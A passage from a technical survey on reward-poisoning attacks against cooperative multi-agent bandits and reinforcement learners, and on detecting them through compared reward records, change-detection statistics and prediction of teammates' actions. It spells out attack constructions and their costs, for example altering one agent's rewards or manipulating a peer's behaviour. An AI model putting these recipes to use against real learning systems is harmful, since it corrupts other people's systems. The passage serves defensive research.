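If the system accepts only rewards between 0 and 1, the attack through agent 4 fails. Setting all of agent 4's rewards from A to 0 lowers the pooled average from 0.8 to 0.72, still far above B. To make A look worse than B, the attacker would have to do this to four of the ten agents, bringing A below 0.5, or to three if it also raised their rewards from B to 1. The single-agent attack is therefore a danger mainly where rewards have no natural limits or nobody enforces them, regardless of whether a reward of −16.5 would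 stand out among the teammates' rewards.

Sharing less often doesn't stop the attack. In UCB-TCOM, agents pull one arm throughout a phase of many rounds and exchange information only when the phase ends. The attacker has to keep its own up-to-date count during the phase, but the total change it makes to the rewards is still of order K log T. In DPE2, one leader explores and the others copy its best arm, so the attacker alters only the leader's rewards.

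Zuo and colleagues ran ten simulations of 20 agents choosing among 20 arms for 100,000 rounds. The arms' mean rewards lay between 0 and 5, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Altering one agent's rewards led the team to choose the target arm almost as consistently as altering all 20 agents' rewards did, and the total size of the changes was nearly the same. The rewards were unbounded and no agent looked for anomalies, so the experiment supports the claim about steering but doesn't test whether the attack could stay hidden.

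### When agents have different arms

Some agents can choose only from their own subset of arms. For example, a shop in one country may not stock every product, and a robot may be unable to reach every location. In these cases, the attacker may have to keep manipulating rewards for as long as the agents keep learning.

Suppose there are three arms with mean rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. Agent 1 can choose any of them, agent 2 can choose only the first two, and the attacker wants agent 1 to choose the third. Agent 2 has to pull one of the first two arms in every round, however low their rewards appear, and it sends agent 1 the genuine reward. To keep the third arm looking best, the attacker must subtract at least 0.2 per round from these rewards or add it to the third arm's rewards. The total change to the rewards is about 2,000 over 10,000 rounds, and it grows in proportion to the number of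 rounds T instead of log T.

The attacker might only want both agents to choose badly, without caring which arm they pick, but this can take just as much manipulation. Suppose agent 1 has the first and second arms and agent 2 has the second and third. Agent 1 chooses badly only if it pulls the second arm, which is agent 2's best. Agent 2 then keeps seeing genuine rewards from agent 1 that indicate the second arm is good, and the attacker has to cancel them round after round.

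Zuo and colleagues test whether two agents conflict by removing each agent's best arm from both agents' lists. If either agent then has no arms left, the attacker can't make both lose reward in proportion to T unless its total manipulation of rewards also grows at least in proportion to T.

The attacker therefore looks for a large group of agents without conflicts and suppresses their best arms. For each of these arms, it alters the rewards of one agent. Among the agents for whom the arm is best, it chooses the one with the worst fallback, because that agent is the most likely to return to the arm. If another agent returned first, its genuine reward would start to correct the average. After an initial period, the attack cost depends on the number of suppressed arms and on log T, but not on how many agents the attack misleads.

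In simulations with 20 agents, each with five of the 20 arms, the team lost most when the attacker selected a conflict-free group in this way. The attack cost per round fell towards zero. An attacker who started without knowing how the arms ranked had a higher attack cost at the beginning, because it first had to get the agents to try every arm.

### Does raw sharing multiply the damage?

In the attacks above, the attacker can alter rewards as much as it needs to. Shi instead gives the attacker a fixed corruption budget, Γ, and asks how much regret it can cause under different forms of sharing. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model clips any altered reward to that range.

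Shi's main idea is effective corruption, which counts each change to a reward once for every estimator that uses it. An estimator here is a set of running averages on which an agent bases its choices. If an altered reward enters ρ estimators, a change of size c contributes ρ × c. Shi assigns these values:

| What agents share | Estimators using each reward | Effective corruption | With N = 10 and Γ = 50 |
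|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | N | NΓ | 500 |
| Synchronised totals | 1 | Γ | 50 |
| Recommendations | 1 | Γ | 50 |

For rewards that are single numbers, the regret bound is a constant times

√[KNT log(2KNT/δ)] + Γ_eff log(1 + NT),

where Γ_eff is the effective corruption and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Shi concludes that raw sharing can make the same attack N times as harmful. In Shi's simulations with 5, 10 and 20 agents, regret under raw sharing rose with Γ at a rate roughly proportional to N, while regret under shared totals stayed close to that of a centralised learner.

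The averages don't support this conclusion. Suppose the ten agents have pulled A 1,000 times and would have recorded 800 successes, but the attacker turns 50 of them into failures. With raw sharing, every agent stores all 1,000 rewards and calculates 750/1,000 = 0.75. With synchronised totals, every agent adds up ten sums and ten counts and also gets 750/1,000 = 0.75. The agents act on the same number either way, but under Shi's definition it counts as ten estimators in one case and one in the other.

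The extra factor enters the upper bound in one step of the proof. Each altered reward appears once in any one agent's average, so a budget of 50 can shift an average of m rewards by at most 50/m. The proof multiplies this by the number of estimators across the whole team, which gives 500/m, a valid upper limit but ten times larger than necessary.

The generous limit can increase the agents' losses if they build it into their algorithm. Shi's agents allow for corruption by widening an arm's uncertainty bonus, and agents who don't know which arm the attacker targeted would have to allow the whole budget for each arm. With a gap of 0.3 between two arms, an allowance of 50/m can lead agents to pull the worse arm about 333 times, for a loss of 100. An allowance of 500/m can raise this to about 3,333 pulls and a loss of 1,000. Shi doesn't specify the bonus used in the simulations, so the steeper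 rise under raw sharing may come from this unnecessary caution.

Shi also offers a proof that the N-fold penalty is unavoidable. It considers two possible worlds, one in which arm A is better by Δ and one in which arm B is. The attacker turns just enough of the better arm's successes into failures that both arms appear to succeed half the time. The agents can only guess which arm is better, so they lose an amount of order ΔH over H = NT pulls. The attack uses Δ of the attacker's budget on average for each pull of the better arm, and up to ΔH in total. An attacker with a budget of Γ can therefore cause a loss of order Γ.

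To get a loss of order NΓ, the proof sets Δ = NΓ/(8H). The attacker's expected cost can then reach NΓ/8. With a budget of Γ = 50, that is 62.5 for ten agents and 625 for a hundred, but the proof treats the expected cost as no more than Γ/8. If the budget is enforced, the argument shows a penalty of order Γ for every form of sharing and no extra penalty for sharing raw rewards.

The separation is also doubtful for a simpler reason. Agents that receive raw rewards can add them up and run the algorithm designed for shared totals, making the same choices they would make if they received only the totals. Any guarantee for shared totals must therefore also hold for raw rewards.

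When agents share only recommendations, an altered reward changes only the average of the agent that received it. Suppose each agent made 100 of the 1,000 pulls of A and the attacker turns 50 of agent 4's 80 successes into failures. Agent 4's average drops to 0.30, while its nine teammates' averages stay at 0.80. If the agents pooled their rewards instead, they would all have an average of 0.75 for A, still well above B's. Pooling can therefore keep agent 4 from being misled when the attacker has a small budget and rewards are bounded.

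Counting rewards more than once would be a problem if some rewards entered the same average more often than others. For example, agent 7 might receive agent 4's reward directly and again through agent 5, and store both copies as new evidence. An attacker would then gain the most by altering the rewards that travel along the most routes.

### Poisoning several players' data together

When rewards depend on the agents' joint action instead of each agent's own choice of arm, an attacker can use this dependence to save effort.

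Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn from a fixed record of past play. The attacker changes rewards in the record before the agents see it. Their example is a game with two players and two actions, in which each cell gives player 1's reward and then player 2's:

| | Player 2 takes action 1 | Player 2 takes action 2 |
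|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes action 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 takes action 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The attacker wants both players to take action 1. If player 2 takes action 1, player 1 gets a reward of 3 for action 1 and 2 for action 2. If player 2 takes action 2, player 1 gets 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. The same holds for player 2. Action 1 is therefore a dominant strategy for both players, the best choice whatever the other does. A learner that can see both players' actions will learn this, so the attacker doesn't need to change anything.

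An attacker that treats each player as a separate learner misses this. It sees only that action 1 sometimes gave a reward of 3 and sometimes 1, while action 2 gave 2 or 0. Suppose the record contains ten plays in which both players took action 1, ten in which both took action 2, and 90 of each mixed pair. Action 1 then averages 1.2 for each player and action 2 averages 1.8. To reverse the order, the attacker would have to change each player's rewards by a total of more than 60, or over 120 for both players, when it could have achieved the same result without changing any.

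When the target actions aren't already dominant, the attacker looks for the smallest reward changes that make them so. Each player's target action must earn a higher reward than every alternative by a chosen margin, whatever the other players do. Cautious learners allow for errors in their estimates, so against them the lowest plausible reward for the target action must exceed the highest plausible reward for each alternative. Wu and colleagues show that the attacker can find these changes with a linear program, even in games with many states and steps. But the record must contain every combination of actions, because some learners could otherwise fill the gaps in ways the attacker can't control.

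Requiring dominance raises the attack cost as the number of players increases. With two actions each, a player in a two-player game faces two possible choices by the other, while a player in a ten-player game faces 512 combinations. Across all players, that makes 4 comparisons in the small game and 5,120 in the large one. Wu and colleagues construct datasets for which the minimum attack cost grows at this exponential rate.

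An attacker can also pursue a weaker goal than making its target strategies dominant. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibria for Markov Games* considers two players with exactly opposed interests. The attacker tries to make its target pair of strategies the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The attack succeeds only if the target is the only equilibrium in every game that the learners would consider plausible after seeing the poisoned data.

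### Attacks during learning and through a peer's behaviour

When agents learn while they act, an attack on one can spread to the others without any exchange of data. The misled agent changes its behaviour, which changes the others' rewards, and they adapt in turn. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* considers games with a single Nash equilibrium that standard learning methods reliably reach. An attacker who alters only one agent's observed payoffs can make all the agents settle away from that equilibrium, and the total change to those payoffs grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The paper also finds that faster-converging methods are more vulnerable.

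When agents' actions also change the state of the world, altering rewards may not be enough. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* uses the same standard of success as the bandit attacks, but with a target policy instead of a target arm. Each replaced action adds 1 to the attack cost. In some games, no attack of the kind the paper studies can meet this standard by changing only actions or only rewards, even if the attacker knows the whole game.

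Combining the two attacks solves this problem. An attacker who swaps A for B can also report a reward of 0, which makes A look worse than B. In a longer task, replacing the action also ensures that deviating from the attacker's target policy never leads to a better situation later. The paper proves that this mixed attack works against any agents whose average regret shrinks to zero, even if the attacker doesn't know the environment or the learning algorithm. The attacker does need to know its target policy, which must give every agent a positive reward in every state. In another version of the attack, the attacker doesn't need to know a target policy and specifies only its own reward function.

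An attacker who controls a peer may be able to mislead a victim without altering anyone's rewards. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) describes a victim that learns how best to respond to another agent. The attacker changes that agent's behaviour during training, but tries to keep it as close to normal as possible.

In the simplest example, the peer takes action a or b. The victim gets a reward of 1 for matching the peer's action, 0 for a mismatch, and a fixed reward r between 0 and 1 for doing nothing. The peer normally takes a, so the victim learns to take a as well. If the peer starts choosing at random, matching its action becomes harder, and doing nothing may become the better option.

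The victim can match the peer at least half the time by always taking the peer's more common action, whatever mix of actions the peer uses. The attack therefore works only if r is at least 0.5 plus the margin by which the attacker wants doing nothing to beat matching. With r = 0.6 and a margin of 0.05, the peer must take a between 45% and 55% of the time. With r = 0.4, the attack fails whatever the peer does, but an attacker who could alter rewards could raise r above 1.

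In larger problems, even deciding whether such an attack exists is NP-hard, so probably no method can settle every case quickly. Unlike reward poisoning, the attack would also escape checks of the reward channel, because every reward the victim receives is a genuine result of what the two agents did.

### Whether larger teams are easier to attack

Choi, Cho and Lee (2025) claim that cooperating agents become easier to attack as their number grows. The summary of their short report to a robotics conference describes a fleet of taxis with a shared reward. They argue that when all the agents share an estimate of future rewards, each false reward affects more learning updates. They also claim that below some threshold the damage looks like ordinary training noise.

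The project page for *Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* describes a different experiment, in which simulated four-legged robots learn to walk towards a goal. They earn at most about 1 per step and another 1 for reaching the goal. The attacker places a cube in the arena, and when any robot touches it, up to ten robots each receive a reward of 100. The experiment is meant to compare a single robot with a group under two learning algorithms, but the results table is empty, with a note that the numbers are still to come. Neither account includes measurements that support the claim about team size.

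In theory, when agents pool rewards of unlimited size, the total manipulation needed for an attack stays about the same as the team grows, so the amount per misled agent falls. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker needs a fixed share of the team, such as four agents out of ten or 38 out of a hundred. The manipulation needed to make an action dominant in recorded data can grow exponentially with the number of players.

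Adding robots could also either strengthen or weaken the cube's effect. With more robots, it is more likely that one of them touches the cube, and every touch rewards them all. But in a group of ten, nine robots receive 100 for something they didn't do, and a reward unrelated to a robot's own movements may disrupt its learning without teaching it to seek the cube. An experiment that varied only the number of robots could separate these effects by recording how often each robot approached the cube and how well it still walked.

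## What agents learn by comparing their reward records

Agents that keep separate reward records can check each record against the others. What a mismatch proves depends on whether the agents receive copies of one common reward, separate draws from the same arm, or rewards that differ for legitimate reasons.

### Copies and separate draws

In a Dec-POMDP, the team receives one reward per step, so every agent's copy for that step should be the same number. If agent 4 has 0.3 for step 500 and its nine teammates have 0.7, an attacker or a fault changed agent 4's copy. This check needs no statistics and catches a change of any size the first time it happens, provided the agents match their records step by step. With ten copies, the most common value shows which ones are wrong, as long as the attacker has altered no more than four.

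Agents in a cooperative bandit usually receive separate draws. In the model of Zuo and colleagues, two agents that pull the same arm in the same round each get an independent reward. If both pull arm A, one records a success and the other a failure 32% of the time, without any attack. Only their averages have to agree, and only to within chance. After n pulls each, the gap between agent 4's average and the average of the other nine has a standard error of at most

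σ · √(1/n + 1/(9n)),

which is 0.53/√n for σ = 0.5.

### One altered record among ten

The numbers in this example are calculated from the team's definitions, not taken from a published experiment. Suppose each of the ten agents has pulled A once, and an attacker wants to lower the pooled average from 0.8 to 0.4 by changing only agent 4's reward. The ten rewards must then add up to 4 instead of 8, so agent 4's reward must fall by 4.0 on average, from 0.8 to −3.2.

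A range check that accepts only rewards between 0 and 1 rejects this number immediately. Without a range check, the comparison still exposes it. Agent 4 is 4.0 below the average of its teammates, which is about 7.6 standard errors after a single pull each. In general, lowering the pooled average of M agents by d through one of them opens a gap of Md. Measured in standard errors, the gap is

d · √(nM(M − 1)) / σ.

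In a team of 100, the same attack would put the altered agent about 80 standard errors from the others. The attack on pooled rewards requires about the same amount of manipulation whatever the team's size, but it is much easier to detect in a large team if the agents compare records.

With rewards held between 0 and 1, the attacker needs four agents to bring A's pooled average below arm B's 0.5. The attacker can also spread the change more widely. To lower A's pooled average to 0.5, the ten rewards must fall by 3.0 in total for each round in which everyone pulls A:

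| Agents altered | Average from A for each altered agent | What the ten records look like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.2 | One record far below nine others |
| 4 | 0.05 | Four near 0, six near 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.30 | Six near 0.3, four near 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.50 | Ten records that agree |

The attack cost is the same in every row. If the attacker alters the rewards of six of the ten agents, a majority vote flags the four whose rewards are genuine. Altering all ten agents' rewards equally leaves no difference for the agents to find.

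### Attacks that began with the first pull

Comparing records helps most against an attack that a lone learner can't detect, such as one that turns half of A's successes into failures from the first pull. The nine unaltered records provide a baseline that agent 4 doesn't have on its own.

The homogeneity test of Wang and colleagues draws an interval around an arm's average reward and raises an alarm when intervals don't overlap. It extends naturally to a team of ten agents. For each arm, the agents draw one interval around each agent's own average and another around the average of that agent's nine teammates. With two arms, this makes 40 sequences of averages. Setting N = 40 in the formula for the interval radius keeps the chance of any false alarm over the whole run at 5%.

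If agent 4's average from A is 0.4 and its teammates' average is 0.8, the two intervals stop overlapping after about 100 pulls per agent. If the attacker turns every success into a failure, this takes about 21 pulls per agent. Once every agent has pulled A about 190 times, an average below 0.5 for agent 4 raises an alarm. Wang and colleagues study only single learners, so these figures apply their bound to a new setting that nobody has yet tested in an experiment. The figures also depend on the nine teammates' rewards being genuine and on agent 4 continuing to pull A, which a misled agent does less and less.

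Pooling also improves the original test if the early rewards are genuine. The interval's radius is 1.56 after one reward and 0.69 after ten, so if a team of ten waits until every agent has pulled A once, its first interval is less than half as wide. Ten agents also need only 30 rounds to collect the roughly 300 unaltered pulls that prevent an attacker from lowering A's average below 0.5 undetected. But if the attacker alters rewards from the first round, the narrower interval is centered on the wrong average.

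### Corruption at the source

*Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits Robust To Adversarial Attacks* (2025) models an adversary that attacks arms rather than one agent's channel. In each round, each arm is either attacked or not, regardless of who plays it. If such an attack lowers every agent's reward from arm A by 0.3, the gap between any two agents' average rewards from A stays the same, however many agents the team has.

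A team can still compare its rewards over time. If the attack begins after a period of unaltered rewards, the pooled record of A shows a drop, and the team sees it sooner than a single agent would. The records alone can't show whether an attacker altered the rewards or the product became less popular, but they can narrow down the cause. If all ten averages fall together, the cause probably lies with the arm, and if only agent 4's average falls, it lies with agent 4 or its channel.

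### When evidence from several agents adds up

Statisticians have studied how quickly a team can notice such a drop under the name of multi-stream change detection. Sensors watch the same system, a change affects some of them at an unknown time, and a central computer has to raise an alarm. Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai (2016), in *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection*, give the shortest possible delay when false alarms are rare. If γ is the average time between false alarms, I the information rate of one affected sensor and b the number of affected sensors, then

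delay ≈ log γ / (b · I).

Suppose the agents know A's normal distribution, and an attacker at the source starts turning half of A's successes into failures. Comparing the agents with one another is useless here, but pooling their evidence speeds up detection. One agent gathers evidence at 0.38 per pull and needs about 24 pulls to reach the threshold of 9.2. Ten agents that all pull A gather 3.8 per round and reach it in the third round.

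How much agents learn by comparing records also depends on whether their rewards are separate draws. Ten copies of the same reward provide no more evidence than one, because they all contain the same random variation. If the agents' rewards partly depend on the same events, such as a holiday that affects every shop, ten records provide more evidence than one but less than ten separate draws would.

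If the attacker alters only agent 4, b is 1 and the team detects the attack no faster than agent 4 would alone. Adding up the evidence from all ten records would hide the attack, because each of the nine unaltered records lowers the sum by about 0.33 per pull. Together they lower it by 3.0, while agent 4 raises it by 0.38. *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (2012) concludes more generally that a good procedure should rely on the affected sensors as far as possible and suppress the noise from the rest.

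One way to do this is to keep a separate CUSUM for each agent and add the ten values. Each value is never below zero, so unaltered records can't cancel agent 4's evidence. Fellouris and colleagues prove that when false alarms are very rare, this rule's detection delay is close to the shortest possible, whichever sensors the change affects, and that the rule doesn't require knowing which ones those are.

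Watching more records can slow detection at realistic false-alarm rates. Ten separate detectors raise up to ten times as many false alarms as one. To restore the original rate, the team can raise each threshold from 9.2 to 11.5, which lengthens the detection delay for agent 4 from 24 pulls to about 30. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) finds the same tendency for very large numbers of streams, with relatively long delays when few of them change.

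Agent 4 mainly learns from its teammates what reward is normal for A. If each of the nine has pulled A 100 times, their pooled average has a typical error of about 0.013, which is accurate enough to serve as the baseline for a CUSUM detector. Agent 4 then no longer has to rely on the slower method of comparing A's rewards with A's own past rewards.

The mean reward of some arms changes over time even under normal conditions. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes* (2024) covers streams whose normal behaviour drifts and whose distributions are unknown before and after the change. Its method requires a list of the groups of streams that a change might affect. With ten agents and no knowledge of which ones might be affected, the list would contain all 1,023 possible groups.

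Most of this theory is about detecting a change, not identifying which streams changed. *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* (2023) explicitly aims to detect a change in any group of streams without identifying the group. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) does identify the streams. Its bound on the number of observations needed to identify r out of m changed streams includes a term proportional to log[2m/(m − r + 1)]. For ten changed streams, the logarithm is 0.7 for the first and 3.0 for the last, so a team can usually tell that something is wrong well before it can list every affected agent. The bound holds even if the streams depend on one another.

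### Agents that lie about their rewards

The discussion so far assumes that every agent reports the rewards it received, but a Byzantine agent can invent its record to hide a real change or fake one. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) derived early limits on detection delay and false alarms that hold whatever strategy the Byzantine agents choose. Later work found the best delay a team can achieve.

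Huang, Huang and Lin (2019), in *Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, consider h honest sensors, all affected by the change, and up to l liars whose identities nobody knows. When false alarms are rare, the best worst-case delay is

log γ / ((h − l) · I).

Each liar therefore deprives the team of its own evidence and cancels that of one honest sensor. With ten agents and the numbers from the attack at the source, the delay is about 2.4 rounds without liars, 4 rounds with two and 12 rounds with four. With five liars, the honest agents are not a majority and the guarantee no longer holds.

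The proof uses what Huang and colleagues call the reverse attack. Before the change, the dishonest sensors send fake data that look as if it had already happened, and afterwards they send fake data that look normal. At any moment, l honest sensors and l dishonest ones report opposite conditions, and the central computer can't tell the two groups apart. Only the remaining h − l honest sensors provide usable evidence.

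To resist such liars, Fellouris and colleagues propose adding up only the smallest CUSUM sums, as many as there are honest sensors, so a liar that reports an enormous sum has little effect. They also propose a vote in which each sensor reports whether its sum is above a threshold, and the computer waits until enough sums are above it at the same time. Huang and colleagues prove that a vote can achieve the best possible delay when false alarms are very rare, so one bit per agent is enough in theory.

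In simulations by Fellouris and colleagues with one compromised sensor and two honest ones, the best rule was to stop as soon as two sensors had each raised an alarm, even at different times. With more honest sensors, that rule became the slowest of the three rules, and the rule that adds the smallest sums became the fastest.

These guarantees require the affected honest sensors to outnumber the liars, so they don't cover the attack on agent 4 alone. If a team has to allow for even one liar, it can't conclude anything about an agent's reward channel from a change in that agent's record alone, because a liar could report the same numbers. A detector that waits for two alarms will not flag this attack, since it affects only one agent.

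Agent 4 can infer more than its teammates can, because it knows that it is reporting honestly. If its average from A is 0.4 while nine teammates report 0.8, either its own rewards are false or all nine reports are. If agent 4 assumes that at most four teammates are lying, it can conclude that its own channel is faulty. The teammates can conclude only that they shouldn't use agent 4's figures for A.

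### Rewards that differ for good reasons

Many agents have their own customers, locations or tasks, so their rewards should differ. Suppose arm A averages 0.8 for five agents in a cold country and 0.6 for five in a warm one. An attacker lowers agent 4's average from 0.8 to 0.6. Agent 4 is now as close to the original team average of 0.7 as the agents in the warm country are, so it looks normal. The team can detect the attack only by comparing agent 4 with the other four agents in the cold country, so it has to know or learn which agents should have similar rewards.

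Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization*, learn the groups and look for corruption at the same time. Their setting is a single system that recommends items to many users and treats their ratings or clicks as rewards. Each user has a hidden set of preferences, users in the same cluster have the same ones, and a few users occasionally give false feedback. The method works as follows:

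1. It links every pair of users, as if they all belonged to one cluster.
2. It estimates each user's preferences, giving less weight to feedback on items about which it was very uncertain.
3. It cuts the link between two users when their estimates differ by more than chance and a limited amount of corruption could explain. Users that remain connected form a cluster.
4. It also makes an ordinary, unweighted estimate for each user, and flags the user if this is too far from the weighted estimate for the whole cluster.

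False feedback shifts the unweighted estimates more than the weighted ones, which opens a gap between them. The paper proves a guarantee for the accuracy of the flags and reports high accuracy on artificial and real data. The method relies on the total corruption staying below a known limit. A user who lied consistently enough to exceed that limit could end up alone in a cluster, where the method would compare the user's false feedback only with itself.

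Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, work out how much legitimate differences limit any such method. Many sources each supply a batch of k samples, a fraction ε of the sources is malicious, and the honest ones draw from distributions within a distance η of a common target. The best achievable error in estimating the target is of the order

η + ε/√k,

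even with infinitely many sources.

The term ε/√k shows why it helps to keep records grouped by agent. If one of ten agents lies about A and each record holds 100 rewards, the liar can shift its own average by perhaps 0.08 and still look plausible, because an honest average has a typical error of 0.04. This shift moves the pooled average by 0.008, which is less than the pooled average's typical error of 0.013. With longer records, the liar has to stay even closer to the truth. Without the grouping, a detector has only 1,000 separate zeros and ones, and the liar can set 100 of them freely.

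No amount of data removes the η term. If honest agents' true averages can differ from the common value by up to 0.05, and ten agents all average 0.75, the common value could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80. An attacker can shift rewards within this tolerance indefinitely.

The algorithms in Qiao and Valiant are slow, and the proofs cover only cases where a small fraction of the batches is malicious. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019) gives a fast algorithm that works for any malicious fraction below one half. In simulations with up to 49% malicious batches, the algorithm did nearly as well as a method that knew which batches were malicious.

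Agents may also have different arms to choose from, which leaves fewer records to compare. Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, design a learning algorithm to withstand an adversary who can alter every agent's rewards. In their regret bound, the harm from corruption grows with L/L_min, where L is the number of agents and L_min is the number that can pull the least accessible arm. If only two of ten agents can pull that arm, this factor is 5. An agent that is the only one able to pull an arm has no other agent's record of it to compare with its own.

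Reward records can also differ because of teammates' actions. In the model with attacks on arms, agents that choose the same arm in the same round collide and get no reward. A zero may therefore come from a collision, so agents can interpret it only if they also share which arms they chose.

### What each form of sharing leaves to inspect

The same attack can be obvious or invisible depending on what the agents send:

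| What agents share | One impossible reward | A lasting shift in agent 4's rewards | The same shift for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | Visible at once | Visible and traceable to agent 4 | Visible only as a change over time |
| Per-agent totals, sent rarely | Usually lost in the sum | Visible and traceable after the next report | Visible only as a change between reports |
| One pooled average | Usually lost in the average | Visible mainly to agent 4 | Visible only as a change over time |
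| Recommendations | Not visible | Visible only if agent 4 changes its choice | Visible only if the whole team changes its choice |

Suppose agent 4 has pulled A 100 times and one of its rewards is −3.2. If agents share every reward, the others can spot this one immediately. If they share only totals, it lowers the expected sum from 80 to 76, which is within normal random variation. Totals still reveal a lasting shift, but with a delay. In Ghaffari and colleagues' system, agents send totals only at the end of increasingly long periods, so the other agents can't detect an attack that starts early in a long period until that period ends.

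An agent under attack can learn more from a pooled average than the other agents can. Suppose each of ten agents has pulled A 100 times and the attacker has set all of agent 4's rewards to 0, which makes the pooled average 0.72. An agent that knows how many pulls the average includes can subtract its own record to find the average of the other nine. Agent 7, whose own average is 0.80, gets 0.71 for the others, a gap of 1.7 standard errors that could easily be chance. Agent 4, whose own average is 0, gets 0.80 for the others, a gap of 15 standard errors.

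Recommendations are the weakest evidence of an attack. After ten pulls of each arm, an honest agent prefers B to A about 8% of the time through bad luck, so in a team of ten honest agents, the chance that at least one recommends B is more than half. A teammate that receives nine votes for A and one for B therefore has little reason to suspect an attack. Shi finds that recommendations keep the harm from a fixed corruption budget low, but they do so by leaving out the evidence that could identify the agent whose rewards were false.

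Privacy also limits how agents can compare records. In *Learning with Limited Shared Information in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2025), each agent shares rewards only from arms that it doesn't consider sensitive, and receives compensation for doing so. The model assumes that everything the agents share is true. If agent 4 is the only one that shares rewards from arm A, its nine teammates can each check those rewards against their own private records, but can't show those records to one another. Each could still send one bit that says whether agent 4's figures disagree with its own. Nine votes reporting disagreement would point to agent 4 without revealing any private rewards, although liars could vote too. Qiao and Valiant leave open how well a team can resist malicious sources while protecting each source's privacy.

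### When the attacker reads the records

An attacker who sees the shared records can calculate the same comparisons as the agents. Shi's adversary knows all past messages before it chooses the next change, and Zuo and colleagues' attacker sees every agent's true reward. Either could keep agent 4's average just above the point that triggers an alarm. With the extended homogeneity test, the attacker can hold agent 4's average from A as low as 0.66 after 1,000 pulls per agent, which lowers the pooled average from 0.80 to 0.786. Agent 4's average and the pooled average are both still far above B's 0.5, so an attacker who stays hidden can no longer make A look worse than B.

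The theory of lying sensors also suggests that a liar gains little by reading the records. The liars in Huang and colleagues see everything the honest sensors observe. But when false alarms are rare, no attack does more damage than the reverse attack, which uses only the time of the change. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020) and Qiao and Valiant also let malicious sources choose their data after seeing the honest data.

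Shared records can help an attacker in ways that comparing rewards would not reveal. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026) shows that if an adversary intercepts or infers the random choices other agents make while exploring, that information is enough to bias what the agents learn and change where they end up in the long run. The paper treats this as a different weakness from poisoned reward measurements. A team that publishes every choice and reward so that its members can check one another also gives an eavesdropper the information this attack needs.

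## Detecting manipulated behaviour by predicting teammates' actions

Comparing reward records can't reveal every attack. A shared team reward doesn't show whose bad action lowered it, and an attacker can take over an agent's actions after training without falsifying any reward record. In both cases, teammates can still observe the agent's actions. If agent 7 can predict how agent 4 normally acts in a given situation, it can detect when agent 4 acts differently, even without access to agent 4's rewards or observations.

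### Scoring a teammate's choices

*Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) presents a detector based on this idea for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. Once the team has learned its task, the agents play normally for 20,000 episodes (complete runs of the task). During these episodes, each agent trains a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory from one step to the next, to predict a teammate's actions. The network uses the observing agent's own history to estimate the probability of each action the teammate could take next.

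The observer then scores the action that the teammate really takes:

score = log[p(action taken) / p(most likely action)].

Suppose agent 7 expects agent 4 to choose arm A with probability 0.9 and arm B with probability 0.1. Choosing A scores log(0.9/0.9) = 0, and choosing B scores log(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2. If agent 7 instead gave the arms probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, choosing B would score log(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.2. Dividing by the probability of the most likely action keeps agent 4 from looking suspicious merely because it is hard to predict.

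One unlikely action is weak evidence of manipulation, so the observer averages the scores over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold. With a window of ten steps, a threshold of −1 and the confident prediction above, agent 7 raises an alarm once agent 4 has chosen B in five of the last ten steps. An honest agent 4 would choose B that often by chance in about one window in 600.

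Kazari and colleagues tested the detector on two StarCraft battles, a hunting game called Tag and a food-collecting task, with 400 episodes per attack. The AUC was between 0.98 and 1 against an attacker trained to minimise the team's reward by replacing one agent's actions, and between 0.87 and 1 against an attacker that falsified the victim's observations instead. The observers don't need to identify which attack occurred, because both change the victim's actions.

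In the larger battle, with ten agents and up to 150 steps, the observers detected the action attack in fewer than ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms. Detection took up a larger share of each 25-step episode in Tag. The hunters' first moves there are close to random even in normal play, so no early action looks unusual.

### From lists of actions to continuous movements

Many agents set values within a range, as a robot may do for each of its motors, rather than choosing actions from a list. An observer could divide each range into intervals and treat every combination as a separate action, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With three intervals per range, five ranges give 243 combinations and nine give about 20,000.

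Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by predicting a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, distribution. For an action made up of d numbers, the network gives a mean μ, which is the action it most expects, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the numbers vary and how they vary together. This takes 54 outputs for nine numbers instead of 20,000. The score has the same definition as before, with probability densities in place of probabilities, and for a Gaussian it simplifies to

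z = −½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where a is the action taken. If the action is a single number, z is minus half the squared distance from the prediction, measured in standard deviations. An action one standard deviation away scores −0.5, and one three standard deviations away scores −4.5.

When the teammate behaves as predicted, the score has a mean of −d/2 and a variance of d/2. This is because the deviations can be rescaled into d independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is −½ times the sum of their squares, and each square has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.

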